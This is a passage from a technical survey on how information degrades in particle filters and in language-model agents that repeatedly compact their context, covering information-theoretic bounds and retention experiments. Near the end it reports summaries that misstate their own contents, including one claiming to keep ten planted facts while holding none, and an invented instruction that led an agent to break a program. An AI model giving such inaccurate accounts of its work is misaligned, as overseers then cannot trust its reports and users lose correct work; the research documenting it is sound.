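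$$E_n \le \sum_{s=1}^{n} m^{-2}(1-m^2)^{n-s}\, e \;\le\; \frac{e}{m^4}$$

With $m$ = 0.5, the total error never exceeds 16 times the error from one round. If the likelihoods of observations also lie between 0.5 and 2, then $e$ is at most $8/\sqrt N$, and guaranteeing a total error below 0.1 takes about 1.6 million particles. That is probably far more than necessary, but it doesn't depend on the length of the run. A cruder bound that ignores mixing grows about eightfold each step.

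A particle filter's estimates of the past get worse as it runs. Jacob and colleagues note that the error in its estimate of the whole path typically grows at least quadratically with time. If all 1,000 particles share one ancestor at step 50, the filter has only one estimate of the state at that step, so it can no longer use later evidence to choose between alternatives.

A static fact has the same problem because its present value is also its past value. Each particle carries its own guess, propagation leaves that guess unchanged, and resampling can copy or delete it but never create a new one. In the equal-weight example, 1,000 different guesses about a fixed number would shrink to about 20 after 100 steps and eventually to one, which would then hold all the probability even though no observation had favored it.

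The two-door example shows how long this takes for a yes-or-no fact. Suppose the robot stands still and half of the 1,000 particles are at each door. Random resampling makes the split drift, and after an average of about 1,400 steps, every particle is at the same door, which is the wrong one half the time. The particles can also end up at one door when the observations are informative about something else. If the robot is tracking a person who walks past, it keeps the particles that best predict the person's movements, and whatever those particles happen to have recorded about the door is copied with them.

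The burst pipe from the previous section shows how change in the world helps a particle filter recover from errors. With 1,000 intact particles and a 0.1% chance of a burst at each step, there is a 37% chance that the pipe bursts in none of them at a given step, and the filter may then wrongly rule out a burst. But a burst can still appear in a particle at the next step, and the chance that none appears in five steps is below 1%. Once the pipe has burst in one particle, a low reading gives that particle 100 times the weight of an intact one, so it multiplies quickly. If the pipe can only have burst before the agent started, again with a probability of 0.1%, there is the same 37% chance that no particle includes the burst, but no later reading can introduce it.

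### FastSLAM

In *FastSLAM*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues apply particle filtering to robot map-building, where the landmarks don't move. Each particle is a possible path of the robot, and Kalman filters estimate the map. Each particle needs its own map because where a landmark seems to be depends on where the robot was when it measured it. This helps when the robot isn't sure which landmark it is looking at, since different particles can use different answers.

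Particles that come to share an early path also share whatever they recorded along it. Suppose the robot drives round a large building and returns to its starting point. To correct the map, the filter needs particles with different versions of the early route, but resampling may have deleted all but one version.

Bailey and colleagues found that FastSLAM eventually becomes overconfident, regardless of the number of particles or the density of landmarks. The ancestry results help explain why adding particles does not solve this. The time to a common ancestor grows only in proportion to $N$, so keeping some variety for ten times as long takes about ten times as many particles.

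Bailey and colleagues say that, despite the loss of variety, FastSLAM's uncertainty estimates can be realistic in the short term, and that with enough particles its average map estimate can be good in practice. They compare it to a local search that improves on its current solution without exploring the alternatives properly. Like the extended Kalman filter, it can therefore produce a usable map with an inaccurate estimate of the map's likely error.

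### Resampling less and restoring variety

One remedy is adaptive resampling, in which the filter keeps its weights from step to step and resamples only when the ESS falls below a threshold. Slivinski and Snyder also tested a rule that resamples when the largest weight exceeds 50%. Resampling less often makes ancestry last longer, but the weights are more uneven between resamplings, so the current estimate relies on fewer particles. Koskela and colleagues suggest using their formulas to predict the loss of ancestry in advance and choose a compromise.

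Less random ways of choosing survivors also help. Systematic resampling lays the particles end to end as segments with lengths equal to their weights, then picks $N$ evenly spaced points along the line. If the weights are equal, every particle gets exactly one copy and, as Jacob and colleagues point out, no ancestry is lost. Most of the loss in the equal-weight example is therefore avoidable, but particles still disappear when the weights differ. In the plankton simulations, systematic resampling changed the size of the tree but not how it grew.

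Rejuvenation moves create new guesses after resampling. The filter proposes a small random change to each particle and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the changed particle fits the evidence. Done correctly, this spreads out identical particles without distorting the belief.

For a static fact, however, a new guess has to fit all the past observations, so the agent must generally keep its history or statistics sufficient to replace it. If it keeps the history, one round of moves for 1,000 particles after 10,000 steps takes 10 million likelihood calculations. Rebeschini and van Handel make the same objection to methods that sample whole paths, which work in high dimensions but become impractical over long runs.

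Adding a little artificial noise to the static quantity at every step restores variety with less computation and requires no history. However, the filter then treats the quantity as if it could change, so it gradually discounts good evidence. Rebeschini and van Handel describe a similar use of noise for worlds that evolve deterministically, where an ordinary particle filter has no error bound that holds for all time.

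Resampling and moving the particles do not remove the need for exponentially many of them. Bengtsson and colleagues say that resampling and diversifying the sample help in small systems but do not solve the basic problem in large ones.

### The block particle filter

Rebeschini and van Handel's block particle filter handles large systems by dividing the variables into blocks, such as neighbouring stretches of a freeway. After propagating the particles, it weights each block using only that block's observations, rather than giving each particle a single weight. It then resamples the blocks independently, so a new particle can combine one old particle's estimate for the north of the freeway with another's for the south. This way, a good estimate for the north is no longer lost because it was paired with a bad one for the south.

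Filtering in blocks loses correlation between the blocks, as with any factored belief. Adding particles does not restore it, because this error is a bias and not sampling noise.

For a group of variables $J$ inside a block $K$, Rebeschini and van Handel prove that the error is at most

$$\alpha\,|J|\left[\, e^{-\beta_1 d(J,\partial K)} + \frac{e^{\beta_2 |K|_{\max}}}{\sqrt N}\,\right]$$

Here |J| is the number of variables in the group, $d(J,\partial K)$ is its distance from the edge of the block, $|K|_{\max}$ is the number of variables in the largest block, and α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend only on local properties of the system. The first term is the bias from cutting links between blocks. It shrinks exponentially with distance from the edge because distant variables are only weakly correlated. The second term is the sampling error. It grows exponentially with the size of the largest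 block but does not grow with the size of the whole system. Neither term grows with time.

Larger blocks reduce the bias for variables far from an edge but increase the sampling error. If β₂ = 1, for instance, each variable added to the largest block multiplies the number of particles needed for the same sampling error by about 7.4. Blocks must therefore be small to keep the number of particles manageable, which leaves many variables close to an edge, where the bound on the error is large. On a two-dimensional map, the bound on the average error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\ln N}$. Rebeschini and van Handel present the result as a proof of concept, though they report that the filter could work quite well in simple simulations even with one variable per block.

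The proof also requires every variable to change randomly enough at each step, whatever its neighbours' values. Below a certain level of randomness, local influences can add up to correlations across the whole system, and cutting the links between blocks may then cause large errors. A static fact never meets this requirement, since its value cannot change. Putting it in its own block would protect it from resampling driven by other variables, but resampling would still only copy or delete its remaining guesses.

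## Theory: what a bounded summary can carry

Rewriting a summary, like resampling particles, can't restore lost information. The size of a summary also limits how much information it can hold, and therefore how often an agent that relies on it can be right. These information-theoretic limits apply to any method of compression, including summarizing in prose with a language model.

### Summaries of summaries

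Suppose an agent summarises its history $h$ as $m_1$ and later writes a second summary $m_2$ from $m_1$ alone. For any fact $Z$ about the history, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(m_2; Z) \le I(m_1; Z) \le I(h; Z)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which reading a text reduces uncertainty about $Z$. However well the model writes $m_2$, it can't restore information about $Z$ that $m_1$ left out.

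In practice the second summary also covers new material. *ConCise* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to programs that search for documents over several rounds, assuming that later rounds don't find the same facts again. The paper concludes that early facts decay steadily under repeated summarising. The inequality is weaker than that conclusion because it rules out gains but doesn't require losses; for example, a summary that copies a sentence word for word loses nothing from that sentence.

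Their alternative is to add each round's conclusion to a list and never rewrite earlier entries. This keeps every recorded conclusion, but the list grows with each round. Yan and colleagues allow at most four rounds, but an agent that works for days would eventually have to compress the list too.

### A minimum error for a given size

A summary of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most about 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. Ordinary prose carries much less, because most sequences of tokens make no sense.

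Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, turn a size limit into a minimum error rate. Let $Q$ be a question, $Y$ its correct answer and $m$ a summary of at most $B$ bits. Before reading the summary, the agent's uncertainty about the answer is the entropy $H(Y \mid Q)$, roughly the number of bits needed to specify it. The summary can reduce this by at most $B$:

$$H(Y \mid m, Q) \ge H(Y \mid Q) - B$$

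Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain if the agent answers wrongly with probability $P_e$. One bit is enough to record whether its answer is right. If it is wrong, naming the correct one takes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|$ more bits, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. So

$$H(Y \mid m, Q) \le 1 + P_e \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|$$

and combining the two gives

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

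This is a rate-distortion bound, which relates the size of a compressed record to the errors it causes. If the answer is a random 20-bit code and the summary has room for 10 bits, the bound gives an error rate of at least 45%. The true minimum is 99.9%, because 10 bits still leave about a thousand codes to choose from. For a yes-or-no question, the bound is never above zero, so it gives no limit.

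### Compressing before the question arrives

The bound also assumes that the whole summary can be devoted to one question. That is possible if the question comes before the summary is written, but an agent usually has to compact its history before the user asks.

According to Colaco and Lahjouji, a summariser that doesn't know the question in advance needs $H(Q)$ extra bits, where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the question. That is about 10 bits for a thousand equally likely questions. This estimate is far too low when the questions concern independent facts. Suppose the history contains 1,000 random 20-bit codes and the user will ask for one of them. A summariser that knows which one needs only 20 bits, while one that doesn't must keep all 20,000 to be sure of answering.

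*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about a history of $n$ arbitrary bits and a question about any one of them. Any two different histories give different answers to at least one question, so they need different summaries. There are $2^n$ histories, so the summary needs $n$ bits, and no summary of fixed size can work for histories of unlimited length.

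Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, calculate how often such an agent can succeed. The history consists of $N$ independent blocks of $k$ random bits, and after compression the agent has to reproduce one block chosen at random. A summary of $B$ bits holds on average at most $B/N$ bits about each block. Applying Fano's inequality to each block then gives

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \le \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}$$

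With 1,000 blocks of 8,000 bits and a budget of 200,000 bits, the agent succeeds at most 2.5% of the time.

Reversible compression avoids this limit. The agent stores the blocks outside the context window and keeps only a short label, or handle, for each. If a handle takes 100 bits, all 1,000 handles take 100,000 bits, which leaves room to load the right block when the question arrives, so the agent always succeeds. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that everything the agent knows about the history comes from the summary, and this agent gets more information from the history after learning the question.

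The handles still have to fit, and with 10,000 blocks they would take a million bits. Xu and colleagues therefore let the agent group archived blocks under coarser handles. Their theorem also assumes the agent is told which block it needs. A real agent has to work this out from the handles and the short summaries attached to them, so a detail missing from both can be hard to find even though the archive contains it.

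### Selecting text and generating it

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game in which the agent decides what to keep before an opponent asks a question. In the Context Selection Game, the agent keeps some of the items in its history, such as messages or tool results, up to a size limit. In the Context Generation Game, it can write any message of up to $B$ bits, and a later model call answers from that message. Codex and Gemini CLI compact only by generating summaries. OpenCode can also delete old tool outputs, which is a form of selection.

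The Generation Game is equivalent to one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. Alice has the history, Bob has the question, and Alice can send Bob one message. Alice's rule for writing the message could serve as a summariser, and Bob's rule for answering could serve as the model that reads the summary. Likewise, a summariser could serve as Alice's rule, and the model that reads its summary could serve as Bob's. The shortest summary that achieves a given error rate is therefore the same length as the shortest message that does, so known limits on message length also apply to summaries.

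Suppose a coding agent has recorded the 1,000 software packages a project uses, each with a 64-bit identifier. Later, a user supplies a list of packages with security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. That list could consist of any single package, so the summary has to determine the whole set of packages the project uses. This takes at least 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the uncompressed identifiers.

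Generation can need much less space than selection. Suppose the history can contain any subset of 1,024 known items, and the agent must later report exactly which ones. A generated message can use one bit per item, or 1,024 bits in total. A selector has to keep the items themselves, at 10 bits each. It keeps nothing from an empty history, so it must keep the item from a one-item history to tell the two apart. By the same reasoning, it must keep every item from any larger history, and the full set takes 10,240 bits. For $n$ known items, the selector's largest summary is $\log_2 n$ times the size of the generated message. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how large the gap can be for other kinds of question.

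The equivalence holds only if the opponent doesn't see the summary before choosing a question. It also concerns information, not computation. If a question needs 54,000 bits, no summariser can succeed with fewer, but a language model may be unable to write or read the most compact message.

### A deployed service against a Bloom filter

Tirmazi and colleagues used this theory to measure how well a real compaction service uses its space. They chose questions about whether an item belongs to a recorded set, because a Bloom filter is known to answer these using close to the least memory possible.

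A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. To record an item, a program uses several hash functions to turn it into seemingly random positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To test an item, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is zero, the item is not in the set. If all of them are one, it probably is, although other items may have set those bits. The filter therefore never misses a recorded item but sometimes accepts one that it shouldn't. For $N$ items and a false-positive rate of ε, it needs about

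$$1.44\, N \log_2(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{bits}$$

With 15,000 items and 1% false positives, this is about 18 kilobytes.

The researchers put 15,000 web addresses into a conversation and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it with Claude Opus 4.8. They told the model in the prompt that it would have to answer membership questions from the summary alone and could use any representation it liked. They then asked 200 questions, half about recorded addresses and half about other addresses from the same dataset, and ran the whole test three times. The table also gives the calculated error of Bloom filters on the same mix of questions.

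| What the agent keeps | Size | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full list, no compaction | 910 kB | 2% |
| Bloom filter with 1% false positives | 18 kB | 0.5% |
| Claude's summary | about 1.8 kB | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% |
| Bloom filter of the same size | about 1.8 kB | about 32% |

Random guessing would get 50% wrong. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal and hockey, with a suggestion to judge each address by whether it looked typical. This helped little because the other addresses came from the same dataset and looked much the same.

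At 1.8 kilobytes, even the best possible filter that never misses a recorded item would get about 26% wrong, so the summary's small size explains only part of the error, and the rest comes from how the model used the space. Tirmazi and colleagues note that other models, prompts or later versions of the service might do better.

The task is also unusually hard for a prose summary, because every item matters equally and none can be inferred from the others. To match a Bloom filter, the model would have to compute hash functions for thousands of addresses and later decode the result. It is unknown whether a language model can do even the decoding reliably. It would be simpler for the agent to call a program that keeps the filter outside the context window.

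### What the reader infers

The belief that a summary induces is a mixture of the beliefs from all the histories that could have produced it. For the earlier summary "parts A and B not yet inspected", suppose the parts are equally likely to come from a shared batch or from different factories. If they share a batch, there is a 50% chance that both are sound and a 50% chance that both are faulty. If they come from different factories, all four combinations of sound and faulty have a probability of 25%. The mixture gives 37.5% to "both sound", 37.5% to "both faulty" and 12.5% to each combination with one faulty part.

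This belief is wrong for both histories. If an inspector then finds A sound, the mixture gives B a 75% chance of being sound, when the right figure is 100% or 50%, depending on the history. With the earlier costs, an agent whose parts did share a batch would again pay 10 dollars for an inspection it didn't need.

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, show that the average KL divergence from the full-history belief to the mixture equals the information about the state that the summary has lost. In the example it is 0.22 nats. They also give an identity that separates this loss from the reader's own mistakes. If $q$ is the belief that a reader actually forms, its average surprise at the true state $s$ is

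$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(s \mid m)] = H(s \mid h) + I(s; h \mid m) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(b_m \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The terms on the right are the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, the information lost in the summary, and the error from misreading the summary. If a model reads the example summary and assumes that the parts are independent, misreading adds 0.13 nats to the 0.22 already lost. The data-processing inequality applies only to the information-loss term, so a summary that holds less than the full history can still lead to better answers if the model would have misread the longer text.

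Merging two histories does no harm if nothing that happens later depends on the difference between them. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) uses this as its rule for what an agent needs to remember. *Provenance and Authorization* gives an example of a harmful merge. A fluent summary combines the fact that a person sent a question with a model's guess about that person's motive, so a later reader can't tell which part the person actually said.

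Jeong and colleagues also bound the harm to decisions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much, the expected loss in total reward is at most about 141 times the square root of the largest information loss at any step, in nats. An information loss of 0.22 nats gives a bound of 66, although the best and worst possible totals differ by only 20. Like McAllester and Singh's bound for filters, this bound is too loose to be useful unless the summary is nearly perfect.

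### What could play the part of mixing

Most of these results concern a single compression. For repeated updates, Jeong and colleagues prove that the total information lost after $t$ updates is at most $t$ times the loss per update. This bound has the same form as the $t\varepsilon$ bound for a filter tracking a static fact. It has no term that shrinks old losses, so it keeps growing with $t$ instead of levelling off at a fixed limit like $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

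Repeated rewriting can itself make the outputs from different starting texts more alike. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) treat repeated paraphrasing as a random process whose state is the current text. If the same model rewrites two different texts in the same way, the KL divergence between its output distributions can't grow from one rewrite to the next. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that, in an idealised rewriting process, the influence of the starting text fades exponentially.

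But this contraction moves texts towards whatever the model tends to write, which may be false. Rewriting changes only the summary, whereas a filter's prediction step also changes the exact belief. A correct summary and a false one may become more alike because the correct one has lost the detail that made it correct.

Repeated rewriting doesn't always erase the original meaning, either. Geng and colleagues had four language models paraphrase single sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely next word, their outputs usually settled into a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", a cycle that preserves the meaning indefinitely. Random sampling produced more variety. These results may not apply to an agent's summaries, which are longer and also take in new material.

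An agent that works from summaries would need something to play the part of mixing and bring it closer to an agent that has the full history. Changes in the world could do this by making old mistakes irrelevant, if the summariser removes or dates old statements. New observations could also do it, if they bear on the mistake and the model gives them more weight than its own earlier text. Neither may happen for a standing instruction that the user gives only once, in which case the agent would have to reload the original.

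A contraction theorem would need to show that each cycle removes at least a fixed share of the existing difference between the two agents. Researchers could look for this effect by planting an error in one agent's summary, giving both agents the same new inputs and measuring how quickly their answers converge. Comparing two summarising agents would not be enough, because they could converge on the same mistake.

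## Controlled experiments: planted facts through repeated summaries

In a retention experiment, researchers put known facts into an agent's history, compact the history several times, and check which facts are left. Retention is the share that the agent can still find or use. It can show whether losses level off over repeated cycles, but unlike KL divergence for filters, it doesn't measure the distance from an exact belief.

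### Three cycles on a coding project

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens each and extract 1,146 test questions from them. Each compaction cycle cut the text to about a sixth of its length, a ratio reported for Claude Code. The researchers then added about 60,000 tokens of new conversation about the same project. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to answer the questions about the original conversation from the summary and the new text.

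The model got 90.1% of the questions right when it could read the full original conversation. Its score fell to 43.2% after one cycle and 36.8% after three. The floor is 11.8%, which the model scored with nothing to read because some answers can be guessed.

Most of the loss came in the first cycle, which kept only (43.2 − 11.8)/(90.1 − 11.8), or 40%, of the accuracy above the floor. The second and third cycles kept about 89% each on average, leaving accuracy at 36.8%. If they had also kept only 40% each, accuracy would have fallen to about 24% after two cycles and 17% after three.

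Accuracy probably held up so well partly because some facts are much more likely than others to get into a summary. In the first summary, the model drops most details that seem minor and mostly keeps material it would select again. In later summaries, it also seems to favour old summary text over new conversation. If it had allotted space in proportion to length, the original conversation would have had about 10,000 tokens in the first summary, 1,700 in the second and 280 in the third, and accuracy would probably have fallen further.

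*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has more direct evidence of copying. In runs where GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and summariser, 90.0% of the entries carried over from one summary to the next matched exactly. But an entry counted as carried over only if its characters were at least 90% similar to the old version, so the figure leaves out entries that the model reworded heavily. Such copying resembles a filter projecting a belief that already belongs to its simpler family, which adds no error.

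The early loss in Dennis and colleagues' experiment could also come from dilution by new text. Before the first cycle, the model read only the original conversation. Afterward, it had to find the old facts next to 60,000 tokens of new text. The amount of new text stayed about the same in later cycles, so any harm from dilution would appear mostly in the first cycle, as the observed loss did. The experiment didn't test the model on the summary alone or on the full conversation plus the new text, either of which would have separated dilution from compression.

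The losses also differed by type of memory. The last column gives the share of above-floor accuracy that remained after three cycles.

| Type of memory | Nothing to read | After three cycles | Full conversation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic: how the user likes to work | 31.8% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 51% |
| Procedural: lessons from errors | 9.1% | 36.3% | 93.0% | 32% |
| Episodic: facts about the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 89.3% | 29% |

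User preferences did best, partly because many are easy to guess, but they still did best after adjusting for the guessing floor. A preference such as running the tests before calling a job finished can come up repeatedly, while a server address may appear only once. About 70% of the questions were about project facts, so the overall average mostly reflects that type.

Retention also doesn't measure whether a fact is true. One of the procedural "facts" is that Python has no function called hmac.new(). Python does have it, so a summary that kept this lesson would score a point and mislead the agent.

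Accuracy after three cycles varied widely between projects, from 22.8% for a game-development project to 51.5% for a machine-learning one. A stronger answering model might find more of the facts in the same summaries.

Dennis and colleagues compared compaction with training the facts into the model's weights. The trained model scored 80.4% without any conversations or summaries to read. For each new round of training, they extracted facts from all the original conversations, so this method never worked from its own earlier summary. Some of its advantage may come from returning to the original conversations rather than from storing facts in weights.

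### When the summary runs out of room

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found a different pattern. They stated 20 project decisions once each in an 88-turn conversation of about 23,000 characters. One decision was to use Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 because the client had not upgraded. They then alternated between summarising and adding more work, and repeated the test with five random seeds.

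| Round | Total compression | Decisions kept | Share kept from the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17× | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31× | 46% | 74% |

Here the first round did the least damage, although it compressed the text the most, presumably because the conversation contained a lot of filler that a summary could drop without losing any decisions. If the compression ratios are relative to the original conversation, the first summary had about 130 characters per decision and the third had only 37. The Python decision and its reason take about 54 characters, so by the third round even a summary containing only the decisions would have had to shorten or drop some of them.

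The curve therefore depends on how large the summary is relative to the material it has to preserve. In Dennis and colleagues' experiment, the first summary was already too selective to cover most of the questions. Zahn and Chana's first summary had unused space, and heavy losses began only when that space ran out. Their experiment had three rounds, too few to show whether retention would later have levelled off.

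Their better-known result comes from a single compression, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced 2,000 invented facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. When asked about 20 of the facts, the model answered eight correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other twelve.

The eight correct answers are hard to explain. At the original length of about 55 characters per fact, the summary had room for only 54 facts, or under 3% of the total. Abbreviations could have made room for more, but fitting 40% of the facts would have left under four characters for each. In the same paper's comparison of several models, Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the questions correctly at compression ratios of 5, 10 and 20, all milder than the 36.7 used here. The 40% figure comes from only 20 questions and one random seed, so it deserves little weight.

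Retention can be much higher when the memory has more room and holds what the agent needs for its current task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that analyse data and rewrite a working memory as they go. In each rewrite, most models kept 92–100% of the values they had computed. The prompts stayed at about three times their initial size, compared with fourteen times when the agents kept everything, so the compression was mild. A retention rate for one rewrite is not enough to predict the result of many. A loss of 8% per rewrite would leave only 43% after ten rewrites if every value were equally at risk each time, but much more if the same important values survived every time.

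Keeping the original text in a separate archive avoids this problem. Colaco and Lahjouji tested an agent that read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its memory at different frequencies. When each summary replaced the last, the agent recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end, and it recalled the fewest when it compacted most often. When it stored the original text and retrieved the relevant part for each question, recall stayed near 95%.

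In this test of reversible compression, retrieval worked well even with a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The archive kept the whole document, though, so the test didn't compare two equally small records. Colaco and Lahjouji had also predicted that errors would grow more than proportionally with the number of compactions. Their results don't clearly show this, because even the least frequent compaction lost almost half the facts.

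### Facts that survive or vanish together

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, forced more than 100 compactions in a single session. An experiment with only a few compactions can't show what happens over weeks of work. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, had to audit 64 source files in sixteen phases. At the start, it read a file with ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline. Saha then deleted the file, so the facts could survive only in the conversation or in a separate store.

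In a run with no separate store, the first summary contained none of the ten facts, and neither did 106 of the 108 summaries in total. The two exceptions came after the agent ran a search that happened to bring the facts back into view. The next two summaries contained all ten, and the one after that contained none. (The agent later recovered the facts from stored session files, so its perfect final score is no evidence of retention.)

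In a second run, a program put the ten facts back into the agent's input after each of 138 compactions. The summaries were still erratic. The first three had none of the facts. Of the next 63, 53 had all ten and the others had none. The last 72 had none. Saha could not fully explain the change. But the agent wrote all ten facts correctly in its final report, because it could read them in its input.

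Every summary in both runs contained either all of the facts or none of them. If each fact had survived independently with the second run's average probability of 38%, fewer than 1% of summaries would have been all-or-nothing. The model evidently kept or dropped the facts as one block of text. The 38% average is therefore misleading, since no summary contained 38% of the facts. Because the facts were kept or dropped together, testing ten of them also provided little more information than testing one would have.

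The pattern resembles resampling in a particle filter, which keeps or drops each particle whole. Supplying the facts after every compaction is like observing a static fact repeatedly, so the agent no longer has to rely on its previous summary.

Saha made only one run in each condition, and the second run used a lower limit on how much the agent could read at once. The ten facts were also irrelevant to auditing source files, so a summariser that kept only useful material would be likely to drop them. The search matched only verbatim text, so it would have missed paraphrases, although spot checks found none.

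In other experiments in the paper, the source remained available, and information lost in compaction led to extra work instead of wrong results. In twelve runs of a real coding task with Claude Sonnet 5, the agent's history was compacted at least once per run, but the agent could reread the code whenever it needed to, and every run passed the tests. In nine of those runs, it reread material within the session 61 times, including 24 times when it had already read the material before a compaction.

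### Repeated rewriting and translation

Researchers have also studied what happens when models rewrite a text many times without any new material. This removes dilution, but the task differs from an agent's compaction.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3 Flash. In each call, they asked the model to share the important parts with the next agent. They tracked 26 details and ran the whole chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 calls, after which the number levelled off.

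This is the clearest example of losses leveling off. Names, places and the main sum of money tended to last, while percentages, quotations and hedges quickly disappeared. The text also became much shorter, which left the model less to cut. An agent's losses may not level off at a similar point, because it gets new material in every cycle that competes for space with whatever has survived.

Translation carries a different risk, because the model isn't supposed to leave anything out. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated short English texts into other languages and back for 100 rounds. Their factuality score is the share of statements in the latest text that the original supports. The score doesn't penalize omissions, so it mainly detects distortion and invention.

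In one example translated through Thai, the original report said that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, the text said that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50 rounds, it said that the bus was receiving compensation because a rock had hit it, and that there had been an explosion. By the hundredth round, the bus had become a small car. The figure 50,000 stayed in the text throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

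The shape of the decline depended on the set-up. When each round of translation went through both French and Thai, with two models taking turns at random, the factuality score fell to about 6% by the tenth round and 4% by the hundredth. Translation through French alone lowered the score far less. When a model rephrased texts in English, factuality declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

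Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, also affected factuality. With temperature close to zero, factuality in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. Similarly, the paraphrasing chains of Geng and colleagues tended to settle when the models chose words without randomness. More restrictive translation instructions also reduced the loss of factuality. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current leading models.

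Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured where such drift leads. They had six models rewrite 20 texts for 50 steps and tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a line relating its value after 50 steps, $p_{50}$, to its initial value $p_0$:

$$p_{50} = I + s\,p_0$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process would eventually bring every text to the same value, $I/(1-s)$, called an attractor. Its strength is $1-|s|$. For example, suppose $s$ = 0.2 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling. Two texts that start ten years apart would be two years apart after 50 steps, whatever they are about.

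Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attractors were weakest when models rephrased a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell towards zero. Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than several of the other models.

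The factor $s$ shrinks differences much as 1 − γ does for a filter, but it pulls texts towards the model's habits. Perez and colleagues did not check facts, and a text can change its tone without becoming false. Their results matter more for summaries written under loose instructions, such as a request for anything helpful, than for summaries that must reproduce specified items.

### Omission and invention

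*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined compaction failures in coding and web-browsing agents and classed about 90% as omissions, where the summary leaves out a fact. The rest were inventions, where the summary adds something the history doesn't support, or a mixture of the two.

In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary instead contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program by following it. In a browsing task, the agent had identified an 18-inch performer as Tom Thumb. The summary replaced his name with Jeffrey Hudson's, which was both an omission and an invention, and the agent then searched for the wrong man.

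The agents in this study used Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, so the 90% may not hold for larger models. Chen and colleagues also found that errors usually affected behaviour quickly. In the browsing tasks, 97% of the first visible deviations came at the next step, and in the coding tasks 88% came within three steps. A check that compares the summary only with the original history can miss an omission, because leaving something out doesn't contradict the history.

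Omissions are often easier to recover from. When Zahn and Chana asked about a missing drug fact, the model replied that it didn't know, and an agent with an archive could have looked it up. But recovery depends on someone asking. Even if every statement in a summary is true, leaving out the client's veto of a particular database may lead the agent to assume that database is acceptable and choose it because it is a common default.

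Models can also introduce inventions into text they are supposed to preserve. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long sequences of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, so an individual document could stay intact for several steps and then lose a lot at once. Expressing the damage as a steady rate, here about 1.4% per interaction, can hide such jumps, as an average would have in Saha's experiment.

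In Saha's second run, a false plan passed uncorrected through successive summaries. The audit had 64 files and 16 phases, but the agent began to work from a plan that included "Phase 52: Files 203–206". It skipped two real phases, audited some finished files again and searched for a specification that had never existed. In an earlier trial, a summary included the claim that it preserved all ten planted facts, but it contained none of them. The program that restored those facts after every compaction could not correct the plan, because Saha had not put the list of phases and files in its store.

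## Controlled experiments: summaries that drop competing hypotheses

Suppose an agent calls an online service three times and every call times out. The service may have shut down permanently, or it may be temporarily limiting the agent's calls. Assume the two explanations start out equally likely, and that each call to a rate-limited service has a one in five chance of getting through. After three timeouts, there is a 66% chance that the service has shut down and a 34% chance that it is rate-limiting the agent. If rate limits always lift within an hour, one more call after that would show which explanation is right, and the call would have a 34% chance of succeeding.

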